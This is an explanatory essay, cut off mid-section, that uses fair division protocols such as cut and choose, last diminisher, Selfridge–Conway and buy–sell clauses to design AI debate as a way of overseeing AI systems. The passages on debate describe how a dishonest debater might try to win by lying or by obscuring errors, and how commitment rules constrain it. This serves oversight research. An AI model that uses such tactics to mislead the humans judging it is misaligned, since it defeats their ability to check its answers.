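# Fair division protocols as a source of designs for adversarial AI oversight

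## What a fair division protocol and an AI debate each promise

Fair division is the study of how to share a good among people who want different parts of it. In its best-known procedure, "I cut, you choose", one person divides a cake in two and the other takes whichever piece they like better. AI debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a human, who decides which one won, and the developers train both systems to win.

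The person running a cake division does not know what the players want, just as the judge of an AI debate does not know the right answer. In both cases, the designer relies on self-interested players and tries to write rules that lead them to produce a good outcome.

### The cake and the referee's two questions

The Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus formulated the cake problem in 1948, and researchers still use much the same model. *Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption* (Psomas, 2026) represents the cake as the interval from 0 to 1, and an allocation gives each of n players a piece that doesn't overlap with anyone else's. The cake stands for any divisible good, such as land or broadcasting time. Each player has a valuation, a private measure of how much every part of the cake is worth to them. Valuations are additive, so two separate pieces together are worth the sum of their values. They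 are also non-atomic, meaning that no single point has any value, so a player can always cut the cake so that one side has exactly the value they want. By convention, the whole cake is worth 1 to every player.

A division is proportional if each of the n players gets a piece worth at least 1/n by their own valuation. It is envy-free if no player values another's piece above their own. When the players share out the whole cake, envy-freeness is the stronger demand. A player without envy holds a piece worth at least as much as any of the n pieces, and since those pieces add up to 1, theirs must be worth at least 1/n. The converse fails from three players on: someone can hold a piece worth 0.4 to them, more than a third, and still see one worth 0.5 on a neighbour's plate. (The words "the whole cake" matter. If nobody gets anything, nobody envies anybody.)

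The referee is the party who runs the protocol without knowing any valuation. A valuation can be arbitrarily complicated, so no protocol can read one in full. The standard Robertson–Webb model, as *Cutting Down the Tower* (2026) describes it, therefore allows the referee two kinds of question:

- **Cut:** from a given starting point, where would you cut to get a piece worth a stated amount?
- **Evaluate:** how much is this interval worth to you?

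Suppose the left half of a cake is chocolate and the right half lemon. Dora puts 0.8 of her value on the chocolate and 0.2 on the lemon; Emil puts 0.4 and 0.6. Each spreads the value evenly within a flavour. The referee asks Dora to cut off a piece worth 0.5, starting from the left, and she marks the point 0.3125. The referee then asks Emil to evaluate that piece. He answers 0.25, so the rest is worth 0.75 to him, and he takes it. The referee has divided the cake with two questions and still knows almost nothing about either player's tastes. Protocols for larger groups use the same two kinds of question. *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Aziz, 2026) uses only these to reach an envy-free division among any number of players.

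Cutting and choosing hardly requires a referee when there are two players. *Self-Enforcing Protocols*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, contrasts it with an arrangement in which one person divides the cake and the other complains to a judge if the division looks unfair. AI debate is closer to the second arrangement.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who wins. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. The debate is only necessary during training. Once the systems have learned to play well, a user can take the opening answer.

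The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this claim as empirical and say it may hold in some settings but not others. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) used a formal model to study when the answer that wins the judge's approval is also accurate.

A debate about a long argument can be short because the debaters break claims into sub-claims and follow only one of them at each step. The 2018 paper illustrates this with counting primes. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. Bob challenges her, so she has to split her total into four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob picks the second range, which really holds two. Alice splits again, into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob picks the range from 12 to 15. After two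 more splits, Alice is defending the claim that 15 is prime. The judge, who has checked some additions along the way, now has to test only that claim, and Alice loses. With a range a million times larger, the debate would need only about twenty more steps.

Irving and colleagues proved a general version for a judge limited to polynomial-time computation, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. A judge who checks a single system's answer, with no opponent to criticise it, can settle questions in the class NP, those whose correct answers come with a short proof. With perfectly played debates of polynomial length, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which is believed to be far larger than NP. The theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power, which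 matters in the prime example because Bob has to know which half of the range contains the false count. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that a debater with realistic limits may be sure that an argument contains an error and still be unable to find it.

### Completeness and soundness

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) exactly defines the two parts of what a debate protocol promises. Alice and Bob debate a yes-or-no question, with Alice arguing for yes and Bob for no. The protocol prescribes an honest strategy for each of them and a procedure for the judge.

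- **Completeness c:** if the right answer is yes, honest Alice wins with probability at least c against every possible Bob.
- **Soundness s:** if the right answer is no, honest Bob keeps every possible Alice's chance of winning down to s or less.

The definition requires c to be above one half and s below it. Any fixed gap is enough, because the judge can run the debate many times and go with the majority. To reflect the hope that telling the truth is easier than lying, the definition also requires the honest strategies to run within a stated time limit but allows the dishonest opponent unlimited computing power.

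Human judgement is modelled as an oracle, which answers any single question but whose workings can't be inspected. The judge's procedure may consult it only a few times, since each consultation stands for a real person's attention. Like the referee, the judge can't read everything relevant in full and has to rely on a few well-chosen questions.

### Four ways for a strategy to be good

Completeness is a guarantee that holds against every possible Bob. Other guarantees in this literature are weaker, and four terms from game theory distinguish them. In the game below, Row picks Up or Down and Column picks Left or Right. Each cell gives Row's payoff first and Column's second.

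| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 2 | 6, 1 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 4, 3 |

A **safe strategy** guarantees a player a stated result whatever the other players do. Right is a safe strategy that guarantees Column at least 1, since Column gets either 1 or 3 by playing it but could get nothing by playing Left.

A **dominant strategy** does at least as well as any other, whatever the opponent does. Column has no dominant strategy, but Up is dominant for Row because it gives Row 2 rather than 1 if Column plays Left, and 6 rather than 4 if Column plays Right.

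In a **Nash equilibrium** neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Here that is Up and Left, with 2 for each.

In a **Stackelberg equilibrium**, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first and the other plays the best reply. If Row commits to Down, Column's best reply is Right, and Row earns 4 instead of 2, even though Row would never choose Down in simultaneous play. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) uses a game of this kind and stresses that the commitment has to be absolute. Once Column has settled on Right, Row could earn 6 by switching to Up, and if Column suspects that Row will switch, Row loses the advantage of committing first.

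In cake cutting, a safe strategy may not be dominant. Dora's cut at 0.3125 is safe because it leaves her with half the cake's value whichever piece Emil takes. It isn't dominant, because if she knew Emil's tastes she could cut at 0.58 instead, and he would still narrowly prefer the right-hand piece, leaving her with about 0.83 of the value. In a debate with only a winner and a loser, a strategy that is certain to win against every opponent is also dominant, because no other strategy can do better than win.

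For debate, the most important distinction is between dominant-strategy and Stackelberg guarantees, which differ in whether Bob's strategy is chosen before or after Alice's. If Bob has a dominant strategy, it works against every strategy Alice might use. A Stackelberg guarantee in which Alice leads means that Bob can beat any strategy she chooses, but he may need a different strategy for each one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) calls the Stackelberg guarantee technically much weaker and says that training towards dominant strategies is more stable in practice, though the paper is theoretical and contains no training runs.

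### Parameter commitment

A parameter commitment is a debater's binding announcement of a number or rule that governs the rest of the debate. Irving and colleagues already suggested one in 2018, for arguments that pile up many pieces of weak evidence. Debaters could have to state their confidence in each point, and an opponent could then attack a weak point only if its author had overstated it. Three later designs go further:

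- In prover–estimator debate, the 2025 design by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's sub-claims.
- In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice answers every sub-claim she introduces, and loses at once if her argument's fragility exceeds a limit ρ.
- In UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the British government's AI Security Institute, Bob fixes a rule for which of the human's answers he may overwrite, and the rule may cover at most a fraction ε of questions.

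Row's gain from committing does not carry over to these designs. Von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that in a zero-sum game, a player who moves first and reveals the move never earns more than they would by playing well simultaneously. A debater therefore has no reason to volunteer a commitment, so the designer requires one to help the judge.

The one experiment in the 2018 paper suggests how much such a demand can help. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a small neural network that saw nothing else. One program had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. When the liar didn't have to name its false digit in advance, the honest player won 59.7% of games with four pixels and 74.4% with six. When the liar had to name it before the first pixel was revealed, the honest player won 85.2% and 88.9%. The liar could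 no longer adapt its claim to the pixels already revealed, and that alone made a large difference, although the setting is a toy and a digit is a cruder commitment than a probability.

### How far the two fields correspond

Almost no published work connects fair division to AI debate. Two brief searches, one of research preprints and one of the wider web, found nothing that joins cake cutting to AI debate. Li and colleagues cite no fair division research, although their Alice divides a claim and their Bob picks a part. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda that invites economists to work on AI alignment, covers mechanism design, information design, bounded rationality and commitment, but not fair division. The closest link is the name "cut and choose", which fair division shares with cryptography. In cryptography, it is a check in which one party prepares several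 sealed items and the other picks which to open. Crépeau's (2005) encyclopedia entry, *Cut-and-choose protocol*, cites the paper that founded the theory of interactive proofs, from which debate theory grew.

The correspondences below are therefore an analogy drawn here. Neither literature has proved them.

| Fair division | AI debate | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Referee, who knows no valuation | Judge, who cannot check the answer | Well: both rely on a few questions |
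| Valuation | A debater's knowledge | **Weakest match:** a private taste against private knowledge of a fact |
| Cut | Parameter commitment | Fairly well: each binds one player before the other responds |
| Fair share | Completeness | Partly: every player can secure a fair share, but completeness protects only a debater who is right |

The weakest match is between the players' tastes and the debaters' knowledge, because a taste cannot be mistaken. If Dora says that the left-hand piece is worth half the cake to her, no fact about the cake could show her to be wrong, and the referee can treat her fairly without finding out anything else. Debaters have knowledge about a question that has the same answer for both of them, and the protocol has failed if the judge ends up with the wrong answer. The referee therefore questions the players, who are the only authority on their own valuations, while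 the judge questions an oracle outside the game because the debaters' word is not good enough.

Differing tastes also let everyone do well. Dora's share was worth 0.5 to her and Emil's was worth 0.75 to him, which adds up to more than the value of the whole cake. Debaters with opposed payoffs have no such surplus, so any fair division result that depends on one would need a new proof before it could apply to debate.

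## Cut and choose, and its extension to many players

Cut and choose is far older than the theory of fair division. Ianovski (2011), in *Cake Cutting Mechanisms*, traces it to Hesiod's *Theogony*, in which Prometheus divides an ox and invites Zeus to take whichever portion he likes. *Online Cake Cutting* (2010) cites its use in the United Nations' 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea to divide the seabed for mining. Cut and choose gives each of two people a fair share without anyone having to learn what either wants, and the protocols for larger groups do the same with a few more steps.

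### Cut and choose in numbers

The left half of a cake is chocolate and the right half is vanilla. Dora, the cutter, assigns 0.8 of the cake's value to the chocolate and 0.2 to the vanilla. Felix, the chooser, assigns 0.3 to the chocolate and 0.7 to the vanilla. Each values equal-sized pieces of the same flavour equally, and neither knows the other's tastes.

Dora has the same values as when she shared a chocolate and lemon cake with Emil, so her safe cut is again at 0.3125. She then gets 0.5 whichever piece Felix takes. With any other cut, one piece would be worth less than 0.5 to her, and Felix might leave her that piece.

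Felix can also guarantee himself at least 0.5, wherever Dora cuts. The two pieces' values to him add up to 1, so they can't both be below 0.5, and he takes the one he prefers. Here the left-hand piece is worth only 0.1875 to him (0.3125 × 0.6) and the right-hand piece 0.8125, so he takes the right. Dora gets the left-hand piece, which is worth 0.5 to her.

### What it is worth to know the chooser

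Now suppose that Dora knows Felix's tastes. The chocolate is worth 0.3 to him, so he needs another 0.2 from the vanilla to reach half. He values vanilla at 1.4 per unit of length, which puts his midpoint at about 0.643, well to the right of hers. If Dora cuts just to the left of it, at 0.64, Felix values the right-hand piece at 0.504 and takes it. Dora keeps all the chocolate and some of the vanilla, together worth 0.856 to her.

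*Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting* (2024) defines the cutter's Stackelberg value as what she gets by cutting exactly at the chooser's midpoint, if he breaks the tie in her favour. For Dora that is 6/7, or about 0.857. She therefore gains about 0.357 from knowing Felix's tastes, while he loses 0.3125, falling from 0.8125 to 0.5.

The gain comes from the cake between the two midpoints. Dora needs only the cake to the left of 0.3125 for her half, and Felix needs only the cake to the right of 0.643 for his. The stretch in between is worth 0.357 to Dora and 0.3125 to Felix. It goes to the chooser if the cutter is ignorant and to the cutter if she is fully informed.

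Partial knowledge of the chooser's preferences can help the cutter almost as much as complete knowledge. If Felix truthfully tells Dora that he prefers the vanilla half to the chocolate half, she can cut at 0.5 and be certain of keeping the chocolate, which is worth 0.8 to her. That one yes-or-no answer gains her 0.3 out of a possible 0.357. Felix gets 0.7 instead of the 0.8125 he would have got by saying nothing. *Information Theoretic cutting of a cake* (2012) studies how much each player gains per bit of information exchanged. It suggests giving the cutter partial information to offset the chooser's advantage, and it compares the cutter to a seller who names a price and the chooser to a customer who either buys or keeps the money.

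Ianovski points out, however, that a cutter who misjudges the chooser can end up with the worse piece and envy him. Suppose that Dora cuts at 0.64 but Felix puts 0.35 of his value on the chocolate and 0.65 on the vanilla. He then values the left-hand piece at 0.532 and takes it, which leaves Dora with 0.144. Since her two pieces always add up to 1, she loses as much by guessing wrong as she gains by guessing right, compared with an even cut. If she cares only about her average result, the gamble is worth taking as soon as she is more than 50% sure which piece Felix will take. Otherwise, she can stay at 0.3125, which guarantees her half.

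The value of knowing the other player's tastes also depends on how many cuts the rules allow. If the vanilla is in the middle of the cake, from 0.25 to 0.75, with chocolate at both ends, both players have their midpoint at 0.5, so with a single cut Dora gains nothing by knowing Felix's tastes. But if she may cut twice and offer the middle piece against the two ends together, she can make the middle piece a strip of vanilla just over 0.357 long. Felix values it at slightly more than a half and takes it, and Dora keeps the rest, worth almost 0.857 to her. *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert* (2026) works out a similar case, in which the cutter values the whole cake evenly and the chooser's favourite parts are worth 1.5 to him per unit of length. A third of the cake, taken from those parts, is worth half the cake to him, so the cutter can keep two thirds.

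An ignorant player would therefore rather choose, and a well-informed one would rather cut. *Efficient Egalitarian Equivalent Allocations over a Single Good* (LiCalzi and Nicolò, 2005) notes that when everyone knows everyone's tastes, dividing and choosing selects the efficient envy-free division that is best for the divider, so the players are likely to quarrel over who divides. One remedy it describes is Crawford's 1979 scheme for sharing several uniform goods, in which the players bid for the divider's role. There is exactly one price at which every player is indifferent between dividing and choosing.

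### Rules and advice

The sentence "Dora cuts the cake into two equal pieces" mixes up two kinds of instruction. The referee can see whether Dora has cut the cake in two, but only Dora can tell whether the pieces are equal to her. Gasarch, in *Envy-Free Discrete Protocols*, keeps them apart by writing what a player must do as plain text and adding in brackets what the player would be wise to do. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, uses the same layout and says that the bracketed parts are strictly speaking not part of the procedure. In this form, cut and choose reads:

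1. One player cuts the cake into two pieces. (Make them worth the same to you.)
2. The other player takes one piece, and the cutter gets the other. (Take the one you prefer.)

The referee has to enforce only the plain text. If Dora ignores the advice and cuts at 0.2, Felix takes the right-hand piece and Dora gets only 0.32, but Felix still gets more than his half. If Dora follows the advice and Felix ignores it by taking the piece he likes less, Dora still gets her 0.5. Neither can push the other below a half by ignoring the bracketed advice, so the referee doesn't need to know whether anyone has followed it, which no referee could check anyway.

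It also shows how to decide what belongs outside the brackets. A rule has to forbid any action that could push another player below their fair share, such as Dora cutting again after Felix has chosen. If an action can only damage the player's own guarantee, advice is enough.

Gasarch, in *Cut and Choose (cc)*, calls the protocol cheat-proof because a player who ignores the advice may end up with less. But a player can also gain by ignoring it, as an informed Dora does. A truthful protocol would rule that out, because no player could gain by misreporting their valuation. Cut and choose has the weaker property that Ianovski calls weak truthfulness, which means that a player who follows the advice is sure of a fair share and loses that certainty by departing from it.

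### Last diminisher

With three or more players, one cut and one choice can't satisfy everyone. In the 1940s Steinhaus and his fellow Polish mathematicians Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster found a protocol for any number of players, which they published in 1948. Researchers call it last diminisher. For n players, with the advice in brackets, it goes like this:

1. The first player cuts a piece from the cake. (Make it worth exactly 1/n to you.)
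2. The piece goes round the other players in turn, and each may trim it or let it pass. (If it is worth more than 1/n to you, trim it to exactly 1/n. Otherwise let it pass.)
3. Whoever last cut or trimmed the piece takes it and leaves the game. The trimmings go back into the cake.
4. The remaining players repeat the process with the remaining cake. When only two are left, they play cut and choose.

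Suppose Gita, who likes chocolate and vanilla equally, joins Dora and Felix. The cake is again chocolate on the left and vanilla on the right, and everyone follows the advice. Felix goes first and cuts off the part from 0 to 0.524, which is worth a third to him because he cares little for chocolate. Gita values that piece at 0.524 and trims it to end at 0.333. Dora values the trimmed piece at 0.533 and trims it again to end at 0.208. She trimmed last, so she takes the piece, which is worth a third to her. The rest of the cake is worth 0.875 to Felix and 0.792 to Gita. Gita cuts it at 0.604 and Felix takes the right-hand part.

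Each row of the table gives one player's valuation of all three pieces, with the player's own piece in bold.

| | Dora's piece | Gita's piece | Felix's piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dora** | **0.333** | 0.508 | 0.158 |
| **Gita** | 0.208 | **0.396** | 0.396 |
| **Felix** | 0.125 | 0.321 | **0.554** |

All three players have at least a third. That is no accident of the numbers, and the proof needs only a few lines.

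**Claim.** A player who follows the advice gets a piece worth at least 1/n to them, whatever the others do.

**Proof.** Call the player Dora. We show that as long as she is in the game with k players left, including her, the remaining cake is worth at least k/n to her. This is true at the start, when k = n and the whole cake is worth 1. Now consider any round.

- If Dora is the last to cut or trim the piece, she takes it. She made it worth exactly 1/n, so she has her share.
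- If someone else takes the piece, it was worth at most 1/n to Dora when she last saw it or, if she cut it herself, when she passed it on. Later players can only have made it smaller. The cake that remains is therefore worth at least k/n − 1/n = (k − 1)/n to her, and there are k − 1 players left.

If Dora is still in the game when two players are left, the remaining cake is worth at least 2/n to her. Cut and choose gives her at least half of that, which is 1/n. ∎

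Ianovski proves the result by the same kind of induction, without assuming anything about how the other players behave. The result therefore holds even if they are foolish, spiteful or colluding.

A spiteful trim can even help the player it targets. Suppose the players had gone in the order Felix, Dora, Gita, and Gita had trimmed Dora's piece from 0.208 to 0.15 out of spite. Gita would then have had to take a piece worth only 0.15 to her. Dora would have shared the remaining cake, worth 0.76 to her, with only Felix, so her guaranteed share would have risen from 0.333 to 0.38.

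In 1961 Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier turned the idea into a continuous procedure. A referee moves a knife slowly across the cake from left to right, and the first player to shout "stop" gets everything to the left of it. Endriss observes that nobody can program a player to react at exactly the right instant, but the referee can ask everyone beforehand where they would shout. The result is very similar to last diminisher.

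### Even–Paz halving

Last diminisher is slow because every round goes through all the remaining players to get rid of just one of them. In 1984 Shimon Even and Azaria Paz published a protocol that splits the group in half instead. It is easiest to follow with four players, so let Emil join in, with 0.4 of his value on the chocolate and 0.6 on the vanilla. Everyone marks the point that cuts the cake in half by their own valuation:

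- Dora marks 0.3125.
- Gita marks 0.5.
- Emil marks 0.583.
- Felix marks 0.643.

The referee cuts at the second mark from the left, which is Gita's. Dora and Gita, who made the two leftmost marks, will share the left-hand part, and Emil and Felix will share the right-hand part. Each player values their pair's part at half the cake or more: 0.8 for Dora, 0.5 for Gita, 0.6 for Emil and 0.7 for Felix. Each pair then halves its part in the same way, so everyone ends up with at least a quarter by their own valuation: 0.4 for Dora, 0.25 for Gita, 0.3 for Emil and 0.35 for Felix.

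An odd number of players needs a small adjustment. Endriss gives the example of seven players, who each mark the point that leaves 3/7 of the value on the left and 4/7 on the right. The referee cuts at the third mark from the left. The three players with the leftmost marks value the left part at 3/7 or more and share it, while the other four value the right part at 4/7 or more and share that, so there is at least 1/7 for each player.

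Shah proves the guarantee by induction in the lecture slides *CSC304 L18*, for groups whose size is a power of two. If n/2 players share a piece that each values at half the cake or more, and the protocol gives each of them at least 2/n of that piece by their own valuation, then each gets at least 1/n of the whole cake. As with last diminisher, the guarantee protects any player who marks honestly, even if everyone else's marks are false. The protocol needs only ten rounds of halving for 1,024 players.

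### Selfridge–Conway and the problem of envy

In the table, Dora values her own piece at 0.333 and Gita's at 0.508, so she has her fair share but would gladly swap. Endriss attributes this to players leaving one at a time. After Dora has taken her piece, she has no say in how the others divide the rest, and one of them may get a piece that she values far more than her own. Her piece stays proportional whatever happens later, but whether she envies another player depends on pieces that nobody has cut when she leaves.

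John Selfridge and John Conway each found a solution for three players in about 1960, but neither published it. The solution has two phases, with Gita as the cutter, Felix as the trimmer and Dora as the first to pick.

1. Gita cuts the cake into three. (Make the pieces worth the same to you.)
2. Felix may trim one piece, and the trimmings go to one side. (Trim your favourite until it ties with your second favourite. If two pieces already tie for first, leave them alone.)
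3. Dora takes a piece, then Felix, then Gita. If the trimmed piece is still there when Felix's turn comes, he must take it.
4. If there are trimmings, one of Felix and Dora holds the trimmed piece. The other of them cuts the trimmings into three. (Make them worth the same to you.) The holder of the trimmed piece picks first, then Gita, then the player who cut the trimmings.

Gita cuts at 1/3 and 2/3. Felix values the three pieces at 0.2, 0.333 and 0.467, so he trims the right-hand one until it is also worth 0.333 to him. Dora takes the left-hand piece, which is pure chocolate and worth 0.533 to her. Felix has to take the trimmed piece, and Gita gets the middle one. The trimmings are a sliver of vanilla about 0.095 wide, which Dora cuts into three equal parts. By their own valuations, Dora ends up with 0.546, Felix with 0.378 and Gita with 0.365, and none of them would swap shares.

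The first phase leaves no envy over the three main pieces. Dora envies nobody because she picks first. Felix has two pieces tied for first place, and Dora can take only one of them, so he gets the other. Felix has to take the trimmed piece if Dora doesn't, so Gita never gets it. She therefore gets what she considers a full third, and she thinks nobody else has more than that.

The protocol has to require Felix to take the trimmed piece. He values it and the middle piece equally, so he would lose nothing by taking the middle one instead. Gita would then get a piece she values at 0.238, while Felix would have one she values at 0.333.

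The trimmings still have to be divided, and repeating the first phase could produce new trimmings each time. The protocol avoids this by using what Gasarch calls an advantage. The trimmed piece and the trimmings together make up just one of Gita's original thirds, so she wouldn't envy the holder of the trimmed piece even if that player got all the trimmings. She could only envy the player who cuts the trimmings, and she picks before that player does. The holder of the trimmed piece picks first, and the player who cuts the trimmings makes three parts they value equally. So nobody envies anybody, and the whole cake is divided after at most five cuts.

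Larger groups proved much harder. In 2016, Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie found the first protocol that removes envy for any number of players within a fixed limit on the number of steps.

### What the players are promised

In all four protocols, each player has a safe strategy that secures a piece of a certain value, measured by that player's own valuation. *Fair and Square* (2014) describes this kind of guarantee as standard practice in the field since Steinhaus. It holds whatever the other players do. Steinhaus wrote in 1948, in a passage that Ianovski quotes, that "the greed, the ignorance, and the envy of other partners" cannot take a player's share away, and that even a conspiracy of all the others could not.

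The guarantee holds only if the players can tell what the pieces are worth to them. In Hesiod's story, Prometheus wrapped the good meat in the ox's stomach and covered the bones with gleaming fat. Zeus was free to take either portion, but a free choice protects only someone who can see what is on offer. Cake cutting assumes that the players can, but a debate judge is in much the same position as Zeus, choosing between options whose worth may be hidden.

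Three other things that one might want from a fair protocol are missing.

**Efficiency.** *Online Cake Cutting* lists cut and choose as Pareto optimal, meaning that no other division would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Endriss explains that this is true only among divisions made with a single cut. When the vanilla is in the middle of the cake, Dora and Felix cut at 0.5 and each get exactly half. If they instead used two cuts, so that Dora got both chocolate ends and Felix got the vanilla, they would have 0.8 and 0.7.

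Cut and choose can leave one player much happier than the other, even though neither is envious. In the first example, Dora got 0.5 and Felix 0.8125. Gasarch gives a similar case, with 1/2 for the cutter and 3/4 for the chooser, and lists this inequality as the protocol's drawback.

Cut and choose doesn't fully reveal the players' valuations to the referee, who by the end of a game has seen only one cut and one choice. If Dora cuts at 0.64, she may be a cautious player whose midpoint is there, or a chocolate lover who knows Felix's tastes. The referee can't tell which, and doesn't need to, because the division is fair either way.

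### Three parts that a designer can reuse

The protocols share a small stock of devices. The breakdown below is drawn here and does not come from the fair division literature.

| | Indifference of the first mover | Open challenge | Recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cut and choose** | Both pieces are equal to the cutter | The chooser may take either piece | None |
| **Last diminisher** | The piece is worth exactly 1/n to the cutter | Anyone may trim | The remaining players share the remaining cake |
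| **Even–Paz** | Each player's mark splits the cake in fair proportion | None | Two groups each share one part |
| **Selfridge–Conway** | All three pieces are equal to the cutter | The second player may trim one piece | Once, for the trimmings |

Dora cuts the cake into two pieces she values equally, though no rule requires it, because Felix will choose first and she can't predict which piece he will take. Making herself indifferent to his choice is her only protection. Steinhaus used the same idea in a three-player protocol, which Endriss also describes. One player cuts the cake into three pieces she values equally. If each of the other two players objects to two pieces, they must both object to at least one, and the cutter takes that piece without loss. The other two put the remaining pieces back together and play cut and choose.

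However, Dora makes herself indifferent between the pieces only when she doesn't know Felix's tastes. If she knows them, she makes him almost indifferent instead and gets most of the benefit. Anyone who borrows this device for a debate design has to ask what the first debater can predict about the second. Two copies of the same AI model might predict each other very well.

**The right to challenge.** In last diminisher, any player who thinks a piece is too large may trim it, and the referee never has to decide whether the complaint is justified. The last player to trim must take the piece, which discourages false complaints. Someone who trims a piece that was already small enough ends up with less than a fair share, as Gita did when she acted out of spite. Schneier's alternative, in which the second person complains to a judge, lacks this safeguard unless the judge can tell good complaints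 from bad ones. The rules of a debate should likewise penalize a debater who objects without cause.

Last diminisher and Even–Paz are recursive, turning a large problem into smaller ones of the same kind. The prime-counting debate is recursive too, since Alice splits her total and Bob picks the part to pursue. But the debate follows only one branch at each step, because a single false sub-claim defeats Alice. Even–Paz has to work through every branch, because every player must get a share.

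Recursion in cake cutting also relies on values adding up. A third of something worth 3/7 is worth exactly 1/7, so a guarantee passes from one level to the next without loss. The count of primes adds up in the same way, but most arguments do not. A conclusion may still hold when several sub-claims are false, or fail because of one, so a debate protocol that splits arguments needs some other justification for inferring that what holds for the parts will hold for the whole.

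## One side sets the terms, the other picks a side

Cut and choose also works when one player sets a number, such as a price or a head start, and the other picks which side of the deal to take. Board-game players and business partners use this version. Debaters could also use it, with one setting a handicap and the other choosing which answer to defend. The contest would be fair to the debaters, but the judge would learn nothing from the verdict about which answer is correct.

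### The swap rule

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect their own two edges of the board. Going first is a large advantage. As *On 3-terminal positions in Hex* (2025) explains, the first player has a winning strategy on every board with equal sides, but the proof doesn't reveal the strategy, and nobody knows one except on very small boards. Competitive players therefore use the swap rule, also known as the pie rule, which lets the second player switch colours after the first move and take that move over. The opponent will take over the strongest opening move, so the first player does better to open with a move that is neither strong nor weak. Similarly, in Go, one player can name the number of points White receives as compensation for moving second, and the other then picks a colour.

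The swap rule works only because people play Hex imperfectly. Hex can't end in a draw, so after any first move one colour has a winning strategy. A second player who could always identify that colour would win every game. *Cookie Monster Plays Games* (2014) gives an example from Nim, in which players take turns removing counters from piles and whoever can't move loses. Cookie Monster offers his mother a "fair" game in which she chooses the starting position and he chooses who goes first. He can work out who has a forced win from any position, so no position gives her an even chance.

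### Buying or selling at a named price

Business partners who each own half a firm often agree in advance on a buy–sell clause, also known as a Texas shootout. If they fall out, one partner names a price for half of the firm, and the other must buy the first partner's half at that price or sell their own. *Efficient partnership dissolution under buy/sell clauses* (De Frutos and Kittsteiner, 2004) describes how the British cable companies Telewest and Comcast UK adopted such a clause in 1998 for a joint venture, Cable London. A year later NTL, which had merged with Comcast UK, named a price of about £428 million, and Telewest decided to buy.

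The American judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that the risk of having to buy or sell "keeps the first mover honest". Economic theory only partly supports this. Suppose that Dora and Felix each own half of a firm, and that the whole firm is worth £200,000 to Dora. If she names £100,000 as the price of a half share, she ends up £100,000 ahead whatever Felix does, because she either receives that sum in cash or pays it to own the whole firm. Half her own value is therefore her safe price, just as a cut through her midpoint is her safe cut. Felix is safe too, because at any price one of his two options is worth at least half of what the firm is worth to him.

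Dora may do better on average by taking a risk. Suppose she knows only that Felix's value is equally likely to be anything from zero to £1 million. He probably values the firm more than she does, so he will probably buy, and she should ask for more than £100,000. *Symmetric Divide-and-Choose* (Van Essen and Wooders, 2024) gives the best price for this case as a quarter of her own value plus £125,000, which comes to £175,000. There is a 65% chance that the firm is worth more than £350,000 to Felix, in which case he will buy and Dora will get £175,000. Otherwise he will sell, and she will pay £175,000 for a firm worth £200,000 to her, a gain of £25,000. Her average gain is £122,500.

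McAfee (1992) found the general pattern in *Amicable divorce*, and de Frutos and Kittsteiner restate it. A proposer whose value for the firm is below the median names a price above half her own value, because she expects to sell. A proposer whose value is above the median names a price below half her own value, because she expects to buy. As a result, the firm can go to the partner who values it less. If the firm is worth £300,000 to Felix, he will sell to Dora at £175,000, even though he values it more than she does. Van Essen and Wooders calculate that these mistakes waste 6.25% of the possible gain from ending the partnership.

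McAfee also found that the chooser does better than the proposer. In the example, Van Essen and Wooders' formulas imply that a proposer gets about £271,000 on average, across all the values she might place on the firm, and a chooser gets about £385,000. The proposer has the advantage if she knows the chooser's value. If Dora knows that the firm is worth £600,000 to Felix, she can name a price just under £300,000 and he will buy, leaving her with nearly three times her safe amount. A cake cutter who knows the chooser's preferences gains in the same way.

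A real partner may not know the odds. Bauch and Riedel (2022), in *The Texas Shoot-Out under Knightian Uncertainty*, study a proposer who considers a range of possible odds and guards against the worst of them. She names the safe price if her value is near the median, and the range of values for which she does this widens as she becomes more uncertain. Judged by the worst case, proposing is never better than choosing, which Bauch and Riedel use to explain why the clause deters partners from splitting up too soon. De Frutos and Kittsteiner show that the firm always goes to the partner who values it more if the partners first bid for the right to choose. The lower bidder then proposes and receives their own bid as compensation.

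These results assume that each partner has a private value for the firm. Debaters argue about a single fact, so a firm with one true value, known to only one partner, is a closer comparison. *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships* (Landeo and Spier, 2013) uses a firm worth between $400 and $1,000, with every value equally likely, plus $200 once a single partner owns it. If the informed partner proposes, there is an equilibrium in which they name half the true total. The other partner then flips a coin to decide whether to buy or sell, and each ends up with half. An uninformed proposer can only name $450, which is half the average total. The informed partner then buys if the firm is worth more than average and sells if it is worth less, which gives them $525 on average and the proposer $375. Landeo and Spier conclude that the better-informed partner should propose, and they quote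 a Canadian judge who took the same view.

### When the setter can guarantee a half

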